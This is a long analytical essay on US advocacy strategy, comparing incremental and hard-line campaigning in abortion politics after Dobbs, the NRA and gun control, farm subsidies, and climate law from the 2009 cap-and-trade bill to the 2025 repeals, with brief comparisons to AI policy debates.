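Most of the effort to influence Supreme Court appointments came from groups that had supported gradual restrictions. Ziegler writes that leaders of the National Right to Life Committee concluded after Casey that they lacked real power in the Republican Party, whose presidents had been choosing justices who were easy to confirm. Bopp began challenging limits on campaign spending, partly to make the movement more useful to the party and partly to help candidates who depended on socially conservative voters. The Susan B. Anthony List, which backs candidates who oppose abortion, recruited voters for Trump in 2016 after he promised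 to appoint justices who shared its views. Personhood campaigners put much of their effort into ballot measures instead.

But the same people who accepted small restrictions became much less willing to compromise on judges, so this wasn't incremental advocacy in the ordinary sense. In 2005 conservatives, some of them worried about abortion, forced President George W. Bush to withdraw his nomination of Harriet Miers. Bush instead chose Alito, who wrote the decision that overturned Roe.

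Luck also played a large part. Trump won in 2016 by fewer than 80,000 votes across three states. Senate Republicans had kept one Supreme Court seat open by refusing to consider President Obama's nominee, and Justice Ginsburg died only weeks before Trump lost the 2020 election. Other conservative lawyers wanted similar judges for reasons unrelated to abortion, so the movement was not solely responsible even for the part that was planned.

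Once the Court had changed, it probably did not need a 15-week law to overturn Roe. Alabama's 2019 near-total ban or one of several states' new heartbeat laws could have served as the test case. A narrow petition may have made it easier for hesitant justices to take the case, but nobody outside the Court knows. The better argument for the gradual restrictions is that they did not depend on winning the Court. If Trump had lost in 2016, their supporters would still have had the Hyde Amendment, the procedure ban and hundreds of state rules, while the personhood campaigns would have had very little.

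### State bans and ballot defeats

Dobbs had quick effects because legislators had prepared for it. Thirteen states had trigger laws, bans written to take effect if the Court overturned Roe. Some older laws also became enforceable, including a Georgia heartbeat law that a judge had blocked. Ziegler (2022), in *The Next Step in the Anti-Abortion Playbook Is Becoming Clear*, counted at least 14 states that had banned or severely restricted abortion within two months. Bold laws that had seemed merely symbolic therefore proved useful, but only after others had removed Roe as an obstacle.

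Despite the bans, the number of abortions nationwide has risen slightly since 2022, largely because of access to abortion pills, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Idaho measure failed — with LDS Church help — but voters deliver abortion-rights wins* (2026). Adoption of the bans, the third stage of influence, has not led to the change in conduct that the movement wanted, although many women in states with bans now have to travel or order pills by post.

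Voters have also undone some of the bans. Since 2022, more than ten states, including conservative ones such as Montana, have passed abortion-rights measures. In November 2026, Virginia and Nevada added abortion rights to their constitutions, while Idaho voters kept a ban on nearly all abortions. Missouri voters rejected a new ban two years after legalising abortion. Rosenbaum (2026), in *Missourians reject ballot proposal that would have re-imposed an abortion ban*, notes that the proposal also included a ban on transgender treatment for minors, which opponents called misleading.

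A narrower restriction has done better with voters than personhood. In 2024 Nebraskans approved a ban on abortion after the first trimester, with exceptions, and rejected a competing measure to protect abortion until viability. One state's vote is weak evidence, but it is consistent with Mississippi's rejection of a personhood amendment in 2011.

The movement is now arguing about whom to blame. Kristan Hawkins of Students for Life said after the midterms that Republicans lose when their party "refuses to fight abortion". Luthra and Panetta (2026), in *Major right-wing group blasts GOP over 'hundreds of thousands of dead babies'*, reported a similar attack on the party by a leading anti-abortion group. In June, Marjorie Dannenfelser, who heads the former Susan B. Anthony List, discussed why Republicans were afraid to act on abortion pills before the election, according to The Catholic Herald's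 *Why the pro-life movement feels abandoned by Trump*. The movement's alliance with Republicans changed the Supreme Court, but it has been less useful since Roe was overturned because Republican politicians now have to answer for actual bans.

Abortion opponents still disagree about strategy. Some activists call themselves abolitionists and reject any law with exceptions. The Washington Examiner's *In defense of pro-life incrementalism* instead calls this the "no compromise" position. Many of these activists also want the law to punish women who have abortions. In May 2022, Louisiana legislators considered a bill that would have allowed such penalties. About 70 anti-abortion groups, including the National Right to Life Committee, signed a letter opposing the penalties, and the state's House removed them from the bill.

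Abortion opponents have still mostly failed to win personhood itself. Ziegler found in 2024 that 21 states treated a fetus or embryo as a person in homicide law from the earliest stages of pregnancy, but that no state supreme court had recognised constitutional personhood. Alabama's court went furthest that February, when it ruled that frozen embryos counted as children under the state's wrongful death law. Several fertility clinics stopped treating patients, and within three weeks the Republican legislature passed a law to protect clinics from lawsuits.

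## The gun lobby and the farm lobby in Washington

Abortion opponents pursued one goal with two strategies, whereas the American gun and farm lobbies are each known for a single strategy. The National Rifle Association (NRA), the best-known gun-rights group, has a reputation for refusing nearly every restriction on guns. Farm groups, in Levin's account, quietly befriend everybody and collect their subsidies. Both reputations are only partly accurate.

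### The NRA's turn against compromise

The NRA used to compromise. Its leaders supported the bill that became the Gun Control Act of 1968, as Smyth recounts in *Crossfire*. Kristin Goss (2004) notes in *Policy, Politics, and Paradox* that the NRA gave "qualified" support to a waiting period for handgun buyers as late as 1975.

That ended at the annual meeting in Cincinnati in May 1977. The leaders wanted to move the headquarters from the Washington area to Colorado, and the members were divided over whether to focus on shooting competitions or politics. About 1,100 voting members attended, according to American Rifleman's *Cincinnati '77* (2019), the NRA's own account. In an all-night session, they replaced the leaders with a group headed by Harlon Carter, a former chief lobbyist. Carter summed up his approach in a letter to the members: "no compromise. No gun legislation." Membership tripled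 over the next few years, according to Illawarra Mercury's *How gun rights radicals took over the NRA*.

The hard line may have attracted some of those members, but Goss attributes the growth partly to gun-control groups' attempts to ban handguns. She reports that membership doubled to 2.4 million in the three years to 1982. People may have joined because they feared losing their guns, regardless of the NRA's policy on compromise.

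The new leaders were also less rigid than Carter's slogan. In 1982 the NRA dismissed its chief lobbyist, Neal Knox, for being too aggressive, reportedly at Senator Bob Dole's request. The source for this is AmmoLand's *1984 NRA Annual Meeting in Milwaukee* (2025), a partisan account by someone who was there for the later fight over Knox's removal. In 1986 Congress passed the Firearm Owners' Protection Act, which repealed significant parts of the 1968 law. Among other things, it let dealers sell rifles and shotguns to people from other states and limited routine federal inspections to one a year. The act was the NRA's biggest victory in Congress, but it was a compromise, because the NRA supported the bill even though the House had added a ban on new machine guns for civilians.

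### How a fixed position wins votes

The NRA grades candidates from A to F. *NRA PVF grades* (2015), published by its political action committee, NRA-PVF, reserves the top grade for legislators who have an excellent voting record and have worked hard to promote gun rights. Candidates who have never held office can earn a separate grade by answering a questionnaire.

The grades depend only on guns, but the NRA is pragmatic about whom it endorses. *The How & Why Behind NRA-PVF's Endorsement Policies* (2010), from the NRA's lobbying arm, NRA-ILA, explains that the NRA supports a pro-gun incumbent over a pro-gun challenger, regardless of party, and considers whether a candidate can win. A legislator who votes with the NRA can therefore expect its help at the next election, even against someone who promises to do more. Volunteers then make phone calls, visit voters at home and register new ones.

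The NRA also spent decades persuading gun owners to see themselves as a group. The political scientist Matthew Lacombe read every editorial in its main magazine from 1930 to 2008. He reports in *This is how the NRA politically weaponized its membership* (Good Authority, 2017) that nearly three-quarters described gun regulation as an attack on gun owners' identity. Almost two-thirds of pro-gun letters to four newspapers used similar language, and the letters changed as the editorials did. Letters supporting regulation showed little sign of a shared identity. The NRA may have taken some of its themes from its readers, but in the surveys Lacombe cites, gun owners are more likely than gun-control supporters to contact officials and to vote on this issue alone.

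Bouton, Conconi and colleagues (2019), in *The Tyranny of the Single Minded*, tested whether such voters change how senators vote. Senators serve six-year terms, and a third of the seats are up for election every two years, so at any vote some senators are close to an election and others are far from one. Across 15 votes on guns, Democrats were about 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to take the pro-gun side in the last two years of their terms than earlier. Republicans, who mostly voted that way already, did not change, and neither did senators who were retiring or held safe seats. Tom Harkin, an Iowa Democrat, took part in 11 of these votes and took the pro-gun side once, in the only one held shortly before he faced re-election.

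Fifteen votes is a small sample, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the pattern fits fear of losing an election better than persuasion. Money is a less likely explanation because Bouton and colleagues found that spending on gun lobbying was only about 2% of what finance or health interests spent.

This method works best on politicians who might vote either way, and few remain. InfluenceWatch cites a finding by the news outlet The Trace that more than a quarter of Democratic candidates for federal office had an A grade in 2010. By 2020 only one did, and 92% had an F. A Democrat who is certain to get an F has little to lose by voting for another gun restriction.

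### The campaigns to ban handguns

American gun-control groups first asked for much more than most of them do now. Two national organisations formed in 1974 to seek a ban on private handguns, and one of them, the National Council to Control Handguns, thought Congress could pass it within eight years. When President Ford proposed a ban on making cheap, poor-quality handguns, the council opposed it, calling it "a disaster" that gave only an illusion of control. The council preferred a bill from Representative John Conyers, which failed in a subcommittee where only Conyers voted for it.

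Activists then tried appealing directly to voters. Massachusetts, a liberal state, rejected a handgun ban by two to one in 1976. The group behind the proposal disbanded two years later, saying that legislators would no longer support gun control after such a heavy defeat. In 1982 Californians voted on a milder measure that would have let owners keep registered handguns but stopped new sales. It led by 60% to 40% in June and lost by about the same margin in November. A later poll suggested that registration alone might have passed.

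Goss argues that these campaigns helped prevent a mass movement for gun control. Polls had shown for decades that most Americans wanted stricter gun laws but did not want to ban handguns, so calling for a ban excluded most potential supporters. The focus on Congress also left supporters with little to do except write letters. The campaigns also gave the NRA a believable threat to use in recruiting rural owners of rifles and shotguns, many of whom had never cared much for handguns. In 1975, when a petition sought to ban handgun ammunition, the NRA warned its members that shotgun shells would be next.

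Bans that passed also provoked a backlash. In June 1981 the village of Morton Grove, near Chicago, banned handguns, and two neighbouring suburbs followed. The NRA responded by asking state legislatures to preempt local gun laws. Seven states had full or partial preemption in 1979, and 39 had it by 2000. Gun-control groups barely resisted, partly because they thought local laws ineffective and partly because the NRA was far stronger in the state capitals. Companies that want Congress to override state AI laws are seeking the same kind of protection at the federal level.

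Washington, D.C., adopted the country's most important handgun ban in 1976. It lasted 32 years, a real success for the hard line. But in 2008, ruling on a challenge to the ban, the Supreme Court held for the first time that the Constitution protects an individual's right to own a gun, a right that now limits every other gun law.

A good objection to Goss's argument is that the NRA would have fought smaller requests just as hard. Carter wrote in 1976 that gradual restrictions were like slowly heating a frog in a pan, and after the takeover the NRA treated even minor bills as steps towards confiscation. In *Disarmed*, the book that grew out of the same research, Goss blames strategy but also a shortage of funding and of messages that appealed to supporters. The bans probably made the opposition larger and angrier, but gun-control groups might have struggled even without them.

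### The Brady bill and later federal laws

After the defeat in Massachusetts, the National Council to Control Handguns began to move away from a ban. It later renamed itself Handgun Control, Inc., and then the Brady Campaign, after James Brady, the White House press secretary wounded in the 1981 attempt to kill President Reagan. From 1987 it mainly sought a seven-day wait before buying a handgun, so that the police could check the buyer's record.

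This modest bill took almost seven years to become law. The House rejected it in 1988 and passed a version in 1991, which stalled in the Senate. President Clinton signed the Brady Act in November 1993, when Democrats controlled Congress and the White House. By then the wait was five working days, and a computerised check was due to replace it in 1998. The NRA had promoted such a check as an alternative to waiting. The background checks still exist and have stopped more than three million purchases, although some of those buyers presumably found guns elsewhere. This win for incremental advocacy reached the last two stages of the scale, changed conduct and survival.

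In 1994 Congress also banned many semi-automatic "assault weapons", but only for ten years. Democrats lost both chambers that November, and Clinton partly blamed the NRA, though his party had many other problems. Congress let the ban expire in 2004.

Gun-control groups asked for fairly little after that. Hot Air's *Where the gun-control movement goes silent* (2018) reproduces an article listing their main requests, which included universal background checks and limits on large magazines but no handgun ban. The most promising attempt came in April 2013, four months after a gunman murdered 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. Senators proposed extending background checks to sales at gun shows and online. *The U.S. Senate's failure to pass gun control legislation* (Bouton, Conconi and colleagues, 2013) reports that about 90% of Americans supported wider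 checks. Only 54 senators supported the proposal, six short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster.

Bouton and colleagues attribute the failure of gun control to an intense minority facing an indifferent majority. The journalist Ron Brownstein, quoted in Political Wire's *The Real Reason America Doesn't Have Gun Control* (2022), instead blames the filibuster, which gives small rural states a veto. Both explanations can be true, since the bill would have passed the Senate without the filibuster, even with the NRA opposed, and might have gained the six more supporters it needed if there had been fewer single-issue voters.

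Contrary to Goss, an opinion piece from Crooked Media argues that Democrats fail because they propose so little, and it recommends a national gun registry. The 2013 vote does show that a modest, popular request can lose, but that doesn't mean a registry would have done better among senators who would not vote for background checks.

In June 2022, a month after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers in Uvalde, Texas, Congress passed its first major gun-control law in nearly three decades. It added checks on buyers under 21 and funded state programmes that can include taking guns from people a judge considers dangerous. The NRA opposed it, but 15 Republican senators voted for it. The law is evidence for incremental advocacy, because its backers had left out universal background checks and an assault weapons ban, although the shooting prompted Congress to act.

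The NRA was also weaker by then. New York's attorney general had sued it in 2020 over executives' misuse of its money, and in 2021 a judge had dismissed its bankruptcy filing. In 2024 a jury found that its longtime leader, Wayne LaPierre, had cost it $5.4 million. In *Inside NRA 2.0*, Weingarten (2026) interviewed the current chairman of the NRA's finance committee, who recalled tens of millions of dollars in legal fees that nobody supervised. The chairman belongs to the faction that wants to reform the NRA, so he has reason to describe the old leadership harshly.

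Yet gun-rights supporters have since won one of their largest victories. The National Firearms Act of 1934 required people to register silencers, short-barrelled rifles and short-barrelled shotguns and pay a $200 tax on them. In 2025 Senate Republicans tried to remove these items from the act through the budget bill, but Senate rules on such bills prevented that, so Congress only cut the tax to zero. In August 2026 a federal judge in Texas ruled that the registration rules were invalid without the tax. The ruling covered only the parties to the case, but on 9 October the Justice Department stopped enforcing the rules nationwide, according to Durkin Richer's *Justice Department won't enforce registration rules on silencers and certain guns* (2026).

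A small change in a large bill therefore led to a much bigger change, much as the 2007 abortion ruling helped to undermine Roe. The win also depended heavily on a friendly government. Lickenbrock (2026), writing for the gun-control group Everytown in *ATF Stops Enforcing National Firearms Act*, wrote that President Trump reportedly asked the Justice Department not to appeal. The act remains law, and a later president could enforce it again.

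### Farm subsidies

Levin claimed that farm groups get at least $10 billion in subsidies every year through gradual steps and good relations with everybody. They did have good relations for a long time, based on a bargain. Farmers are a small share of voters, so their representatives need votes from members of Congress who have no farms in their districts. In 1973 Congress put food stamps, which help low-income people buy groceries, into the same bill as farm support. Rural members voted for food aid in return for urban members' votes for subsidies. House Republicans separated the two in 2013, but the law passed the next year joined them again.

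The history of the crop programmes is less gradual than Levin's account suggests.

| Law | Main change to crop support |
|---|---|
| 1973 farm bill | Payments when market prices fall below a target |
| 1996 farm bill | Fixed payments, due to shrink over seven years, replace target prices |
| 2002 farm bill | Fixed payments continue, and payments for low prices return |
| 2014 farm bill | Fixed payments end; farmers choose protection against low prices or low revenue |
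| 2018 farm bill | Guaranteed prices can rise by up to 15% after several good years |
| 2025 budget law | Guaranteed prices rise by 10–20% at once, then a little each year from 2031 |

The 1996 law was meant to phase out farm subsidies. Crop prices collapsed two years later, and Congress approved emergency payments every year until the 2002 law restored permanent protection. Spending jumped again during the trade war with China and the pandemic, to more than $45 billion in 2020, and then fell. The main programmes paid only about $2 billion for the 2024 crop, according to Newton's *Updated Farm Bill Math Confirms Challenging Farm Economy*. Crop insurance subsidies came on top of that, and in December 2024 Congress approved about $31 billion in additional economic and disaster aid. Levin's figure is therefore roughly right if it includes all farm support, but the total rises and falls with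 prices and emergencies.

The 2025 budget law is the worst fit for the idea of quiet, friendly lobbying. Under the main price programme, the government sets a reference price for each crop and pays farmers when the market price falls below it. If the reference price of a grain is $4.10 a bushel and the market price is $3.80, a farmer gets 30 cents a bushel on most of the farm's historical production. In 2024, a House committee tried to raise reference prices through a farm bill that would have added $33 billion to the deficit over a decade, according to AgWeb's *CBO Estimate Shows House Ag Committee's Farm Bill Would Increase Federal Budget*. That bill failed, and Republicans moved the increases into the budget law, which needed no Democratic votes.

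The Congressional Research Service's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act (H.R. 1)* (2025) put the extra cost of farm support and some smaller programmes in the House version at $52.3 billion. Tidgren's *Reviewing the Agricultural Provisions in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act* reports that the final law raised agricultural spending by about $66 billion over ten years. But the law's agriculture section cut spending by $120 billion overall, which implies cuts of roughly $186 billion elsewhere in that section, mostly to food assistance, the other side of the farm groups' bargain.

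The only truly gradual part is the automatic rise in reference prices. Colorado Wheat's *Farm Safety Net Provisions and Enhancements in Reconciliation* (2025) puts it at 0.5% a year, or about 5% over a decade. Congress would have to vote to stop the rise, though it is probably too slow to keep up with inflation.

Breaking the bargain had consequences in August 2026, when the Senate Agriculture Committee failed to approve a new five-year farm bill. Roll Call's *Farm bill rejected in partisan split over food stamp cost-sharing* (2026) reported that members were divided over making states pay part of the cost of food stamps. Heller (2026), in *Senate farm bill stumbles in committee*, noted that the dispute overshadowed agreement on farm policy. The committee later approved a bill. Farmers had already secured their higher prices in the budget law, so the delay hurt them less than it would have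 in earlier years.

Farmers also took a hard line in 1977, when the American Agriculture Movement began demanding "parity", a guarantee that crops would buy as much as they had before the First World War. In 1978 Congress let the agriculture secretary raise some target prices. The movement's protests may have helped bring this about, along with low crop prices and farm-state members facing an election. In 1979 the movement's members drove thousands of tractors to Washington, but Congress never agreed to full parity.

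### How much strategy explains

Both lobbies have members with a lot at stake. A subsidy may decide whether a farm makes a profit, while it costs most taxpayers too little to notice. The NRA has millions of paying members, while Goss estimates that gun-control groups have a following in the tens of thousands. Both lobbies also give people reasons to join besides lobbying. The NRA offers magazines and shooting facilities, and state farm bureaus sell insurance.

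Existing law also favours both lobbies. The NRA can defeat a new restriction just by stopping Congress from acting. Farm groups need Congress to renew their programmes, but if a farm bill lapses without an extension, laws from 1938 and 1949 can come back into force and make the government support some prices at very high levels. Even critics of subsidies therefore have a reason to pass a new bill or an extension.

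These advantages can't explain the new laws that the lobbies obtained, including the 1986 gun act, state preemption and the higher reference prices of 2025, because the lobbies had to persuade legislators to act. Friendly majorities and a willingness to compromise helped. The NRA accepted a machine-gun ban in 1986, and gun-rights supporters took a tax cut in 2025 when they could not get full repeal. The gun lobby, though known for its hard line, has therefore acted much like an incremental lobby when it needed Congress to pass something.

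The 1977 takeover allows a rough before-and-after comparison of the NRA. Before it, the NRA had persuaded Congress to leave handguns out of the 1934 act, and the 1968 law passed without the national registration and licensing that President Johnson wanted. Lacombe found that NRA members' letters and calls to Congress far outnumbered those of gun-control supporters in the 1930s and again in the 1960s. The NRA was clearly strong before it began refusing to compromise. It won more new laws afterwards, but the country was also becoming more conservative, and gun-control groups were seeking bans that the NRA could campaign against.

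The hard line may still have helped by making the grades simple. Members can easily tell whether a senator voted for a gun restriction, but would find it harder to judge whether a compromise was good. Bouton and colleagues' results suggest that this advantage is not essential, because they found a similar effect on environmental votes. Republican senators voted for more environmental protection as elections approached, although the green groups in their states included moderate ones such as the National Wildlife Federation. On abortion, where both sides have many single-issue voters, senators' votes did not change as elections approached.

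## United States climate law from the 2009 cap-and-trade bill to the 2025 repeals

American climate campaigners, unlike the gun lobby, have mostly needed Congress to pass new laws. They have made two large attempts since 2007. In the first, environmental groups negotiated a compromise with big companies, but it failed in the Senate. In the second, young activists demanded a Green New Deal, and Congress passed a much smaller law in 2022.

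### The bargain with industry

The first attempt, the 2009 bill, relied on cap and trade. The government limits total emissions, lowers the limit over time, and issues allowances that add up to it. A company needs an allowance for every tonne it emits, so companies that can cut emissions cheaply sell spare allowances to those that can't. Congress had used the method against acid rain in 1990, and it cut pollution further and at a lower cost than expected.

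The US Climate Action Partnership (USCAP), launched in January 2007, tried to design a cap-and-trade system for greenhouse gases. Its members included Duke Energy, BP, the Environmental Defense Fund and the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC). According to NRDC's *Business and Environmental Leaders Release Landmark Blueprint for Climate Protection Legislation* (2009), 26 companies and five environmental groups spent two years on the plan.

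USCAP's *A Blueprint for Legislative Action* (2009) proposed cutting emissions to 14–20% below 2005 levels by 2020, 42% by 2030 and 80% by 2050. The 2020 target was a range because members meant to keep lobbying for different numbers within it. To limit costs, the plan would let companies buy offsets, which pay for reductions elsewhere, such as in forests, instead of cutting their own emissions.

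Representatives Henry Waxman and Ed Markey used USCAP's plan as a foundation for their bill, according to Inside Climate News' *Oil Giants BP, ConocoPhillips Drop Out of US Climate Action Partnership* (2010). League of Conservation Voters' *Climate Change and Clean Energy* gives the bill's 2020 target as 17%, the midpoint of USCAP's range. The House passed the bill by 219 to 212 on 26 June 2009. Forty-four Democrats voted against it and eight Republicans voted for it, according to Inside Climate News' *U.S. Climate Bill Squeaks Through the House* (2009). Incremental advocates had therefore shaped a major bill and got it through one chamber, further than any federal AI safety bill has got.

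The bill would also have preempted state law by stopping states from running their own cap-and-trade schemes from 2012 to 2017. After the bill failed, California started a scheme that still operates.

Passing the bill was harder in the Senate, where it needed 60 votes. BP, ConocoPhillips and the equipment maker Caterpillar left USCAP in February 2010. ConocoPhillips (2010) said it wanted to focus on fair treatment for the transport sector and on promoting natural gas. On 22 July the majority leader, Harry Reid, gave up on a comprehensive bill after meeting the 59 Senate Democrats, telling reporters, "We know we don't have the votes" (EESI 2010). Senator John Kerry said that no Republican supported it, but WyoFile reported that Democrats hadn't united behind it either.

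### Skocpol's diagnosis and the replies

In *Naming the Problem*, the Harvard political scientist Skocpol (2013) compared this failure with the Affordable Care Act, which the same Congress passed in March 2010. She noted that both campaigns proposed market-based policies and made concessions to industry. But health reformers had also built Health Care for America Now, a network of unions and community groups with local partners across the country and a budget of $47 million. The network demanded a "public option", a government insurance plan that would compete with private ones. In the final weeks it dropped the demand and kept lobbying for the bill.

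Climate campaigners had more money, but they spent most of it on experts, negotiations and advertisements that explained little about the policy. In a national poll in May 2009, only 24% of people said they understood what "cap and trade" meant.

Skocpol also thought the bargaining inside USCAP favored the companies. A company could negotiate better terms for itself while its trade association fought the bill. The environmental groups had committed themselves entirely to a deal, so they kept making concessions on offsets and free allowances.

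Skocpol thought the larger problem was that the Republican Party had moved sharply to the right. John McCain, who had sponsored earlier cap-and-trade bills, withdrew his support, and conservative Tea Party protesters confronted Democrats at local meetings in August 2009. Skocpol concluded that bargains with business leaders could no longer win Republican votes. She wanted campaigners to organise voters around something that would visibly benefit them, such as "cap and dividend", in which the government sells permits and returns most of the money to citizens. A 2009 bill of this kind would have paid a family of four about $1,100 a year.

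This is an argument for organising outside Washington, but not for hard-line advocacy. The group Skocpol holds up as a model asked for the most ambitious policy that Democrats were seriously discussing, then accepted a bill without it.

Michael Grunwald, replying to Skocpol in Time, argued that health reform had passed through backroom deals, in which the White House bought the silence of the drug and insurance industries and gave hesitant senators favours for their states. He pointed out that Skocpol had not identified any vote that the outside campaign changed, and that the Washington insiders she interviewed had dismissed its efforts. He thought the main difference was that all 60 Democratic senators could eventually support health reform, while several from coal and oil states would never support cap and trade. These objections seriously weaken Skocpol's comparison, because her main evidence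 that the network mattered is that it was active when the bill was in danger.

Joe Romm, a climate blogger, argued in Grist that the worst mistake was ruling out budget reconciliation, which would have reduced the votes needed from 60 to 51. Romm cited a book by the journalist Eric Pooley, which says Reid raised the idea in March 2009 with Jim Rogers of Duke Energy and Fred Krupp of the Environmental Defense Fund, and they talked him out of it. Rogers saw the 60-vote requirement as insurance that the bill would meet his specifications.

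If Pooley's account is right, Krupp, an environmental leader, helped preserve the rule that later defeated the bill. But Skocpol replied that more than two dozen Democrats voted in April 2009 to rule out reconciliation for climate legislation. Democrats and their allies held 58 seats then, so Reid probably lacked a majority for using reconciliation, whatever Krupp had advised.

Pooley, who had since joined the Environmental Defense Fund, argued in Grist that USCAP had done its job by winning the House vote, and that the wider campaign had a sound strategy but carried it out badly. He conceded that many groups with strong local networks stayed out because the bill did not excite them. That supports Skocpol's argument, since the compromises that kept companies in the coalition also made the bill harder to campaign for.

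Bill McKibben, who founded the climate group 350.org, questioned the value of a partial climate law. He wrote in Grist that compromise had helped in health care, but that after so much delay a small carbon price would achieve less than it would have a decade or two earlier. AI hard-liners make a similar point about small measures.

### The Green New Deal

The Sunrise Movement, a youth group, was founded in 2017. In November 2018, a week after Democrats won the House, its members occupied the office of House Democratic leader Nancy Pelosi to demand a Green New Deal. The following February, Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Markey, by then a senator, introduced a non-binding Green New Deal resolution. It called for a ten-year national effort to get all the country's power from clean sources, along with guaranteed jobs, health care and housing, but did not mention a carbon price.

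Mitch McConnell, the Republican majority leader, quickly arranged a vote on the Green New Deal to embarrass Democrats. Inside Climate News' *Senate's Green New Deal Vote* explains that this was a procedural vote on whether to take up McConnell's version, and that he had chosen a route that avoided hearings. On 26 March, 0 senators voted in favour, 57 voted against and 43 voted "present" (Senate Democrats, 2019). Most Democrats refused to take part, so the count is a poor measure of support. But four members of their caucus voted no, including Joe Manchin of West Virginia and Kyrsten Sinema of Arizona. Manchin's and Sinema's votes would later decide how much climate legislation could pass.

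The next day McConnell told the Senate that nearly all Democrats had "wrapped their arms around the radical policy" (Senate Republican Leader's *‘Green New Deal’ Fails in Senate* (2019)). He was trying to use the bold proposal to discredit the whole party, but this did not deter Democratic presidential candidates from supporting it. Bach (2019) counted 14 of the 24 candidates as supporters by June. All six candidates in the January 2020 debate wanted some form of Green New Deal, according to PolitiFact.

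Joe Biden is the best test, because he was the most cautious of the leading candidates. In June 2019 he published a climate plan that called the Green New Deal "a crucial framework". Inside Climate News' *Biden’s Climate Plan Embraces Green New Deal, Goes Beyond Obama-Era Ambition* noted that the plan left out universal jobs and health care. Sunrise had criticised him the day before for offering nothing concrete, and its director, Varshini Prakash, said afterwards that "the pressure worked". He can't have written the plan overnight in response, but activists had been attacking him for weeks. A former aide to Harry Reid, quoted by Common Dreams, thought Biden had taken a centrist line and now had to satisfy the party's base to win the primary.

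Sunrise still gave Biden's plan only 42% that December, compared with 92% for Bernie Sanders's and 82% for Elizabeth Warren's (Common Dreams, 2019). After Biden had effectively won the nomination, he and Sanders set up a joint climate task force that included Prakash and Ocasio-Cortez. It recommended carbon-free electricity by 2035. In July 2020 Biden adopted that target and proposed spending $2 trillion over four years, up from $1.7 trillion over ten. Activists had clearly influenced his campaign platform, but not yet a bill.

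### From the platform to the Inflation Reduction Act

Democrats won the presidency and half of the Senate, where the vice president could break ties. They put most of Biden's plans into a reconciliation bill called Build Back Better, which could pass without Republican votes if every Democratic senator supported it. Manchin rejected it in December 2021. In July 2022 he and the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, announced a smaller bill, the Inflation Reduction Act, with about $369 billion for climate and energy. The Senate passed it 51 to 50, and Biden signed it on 16 August. Sierra Club (2022), one of the largest environmental groups, described how the bill shrank with each version as it came closer to 50 votes.

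Few provisions came directly from the Green New Deal. The core of the law was a set of tax credits, which Congress had used to subsidise wind power since 1992. Established environmental groups and energy companies had lobbied for years to extend them. Activists can more plausibly claim to have increased the amount of money and directed some of it to poor and polluted neighbourhoods, although environmental justice groups had been asking for money for those neighbourhoods long before Sunrise existed.

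Manchin had the clearest effect on the text. He forced out the part closest to the resolution's main goal, a programme that would have paid power companies for adding clean electricity quickly and fined those that did not. The final law also required the government to offer land and seabed for oil and gas drilling before it could approve new wind and solar projects on federal property. Buyers of electric cars could get the full credit only if the batteries met strict sourcing rules for their materials and parts. Schumer promised Manchin separate legislation to speed up permits for energy projects, a promise that a campaigner quoted by Common Dreams (2022) called an "awful 'side deal'".

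The Sunrise Movement had no votes to block these terms. Its *Sunrise Response to IRA Passage* (2022) called the law both "a forced compromise" and a historic investment. Every Democrat in Congress voted for it, including those who had sponsored the Green New Deal.

The law was not obviously more ambitious than the insiders' 2009 plan. *How the Green New Deal Became the Inflation Reduction Act* (2022), a socialist critique in The Call, notes that the most optimistic models predicted the law would cut emissions by 40%, compared with 24–35% if Congress did nothing. The insiders' plan, from USCAP, proposed a binding 42% cut by 2030, though USCAP's companies could have met part of that through offsets.

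### How much the activists explain

The Nation's *We Can Thank Green New Dealers for the Inflation Reduction Act* credits the Green New Deal movement with making clean-energy investment something Democrats had to pass. Aronoff, who sees the law as mainly tax credits for corporations, agrees that it would not have happened without the movement. Both sources are sympathetic to the activists, and several other things had also changed since 2010.

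Democrats failed with 59 senators and succeeded with 50, so party control can't be the whole explanation. Reconciliation explains more of the difference, since the 2022 law had no chance of getting 60 votes. But Democrats also had to be willing to use reconciliation, and the switch from carbon pricing to subsidies made that easier. A carbon price raises energy bills, whereas a tax credit gives companies and households money. Subsidies also clearly affect the budget, as reconciliation requires.

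Congress had passed clean-energy subsidies before without a radical campaign. Grunwald notes that Obama's economic stimulus contained $90 billion for clean energy and became law in his first month in office. Three Republican senators voted for the stimulus. This is strong evidence that the type of policy mattered, so Democrats would probably have passed some clean-energy credits in 2021 or 2022 even if Sunrise had never existed.

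The movement may have encouraged the switch, because its resolution relied on public investment. But Democrats also had other reasons to abandon carbon pricing, including the failure of the cap-and-trade bill in 2010. Voters in Washington, a fairly liberal state, also rejected carbon taxes or fees in 2016 and 2018.

A more convincing claim is that activists raised climate on the Democrats' list of priorities. As Build Back Better shrank, the party lost its plans for child care, paid leave and larger payments to parents, but climate remained the biggest item. This is consistent with Democratic leaders having come to see it as essential, though Manchin also influenced what stayed. There is less evidence that the activists' huge demands made Manchin accept a larger bill. He had signed a private memo in July 2021 limiting the total to $1.5 trillion, and a year later he agreed to spend far less.

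The Inflation Reduction Act is therefore a win for a campaign that mixed hard-line and incremental advocacy. Hard-line advocates probably made the law larger and more urgent, while established groups supplied much of its content. Each side's influence is hard to estimate more precisely because the voting rule, the type of policy and the strength of the movement all changed between the 2009 bill and the 2022 act.

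Bold alternatives may also have done some harm to the first attempt. Mother Jones' *Is Cap and Trade To Blame* argues that rival proposals in 2010 divided the bill's supporters and gave hesitant senators an excuse not to back it, but it blames the defeat mainly on structural causes such as the 60-vote rule.

### What the 2025 law repealed

Many supporters expected the Inflation Reduction Act to be hard to repeal because companies would build factories and power plants across the country, including in Republican districts, and politicians would hesitate to destroy local jobs. This is a version of the ratchet effect in which a law's beneficiaries defend it.

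It mostly failed. In July 2025 Republicans cut back the 2022 law's energy tax credits in the same budget law that raised crop support, again through reconciliation. The House passed the final version by 218 to 214, and only two Republicans voted against it (De Chant (2025), in *Final GOP bill kneecaps renewables and hydrogen but lifts nuclear and geothermal*). American Action Forum's *Evaluating the OBBBA's Energy Provisions* put the net revenue from the energy changes at about $499 billion over ten years. That is more than the original estimate for all climate and energy spending in the 2022 law, because most of the credits had no upper limit and forecasters had come to expect far more claims.

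| Provision of the 2022 law | Main origin | After the 2025 law |
|---|---|---|
| Wind and solar credits | Older credits, energy companies and established groups | Ending early |
| Electric car credits | Older credits, with Manchin's rules on suppliers | Gone since 30 September 2025 |
| Nuclear and geothermal credits | Energy companies, with support in both parties | Mostly intact |
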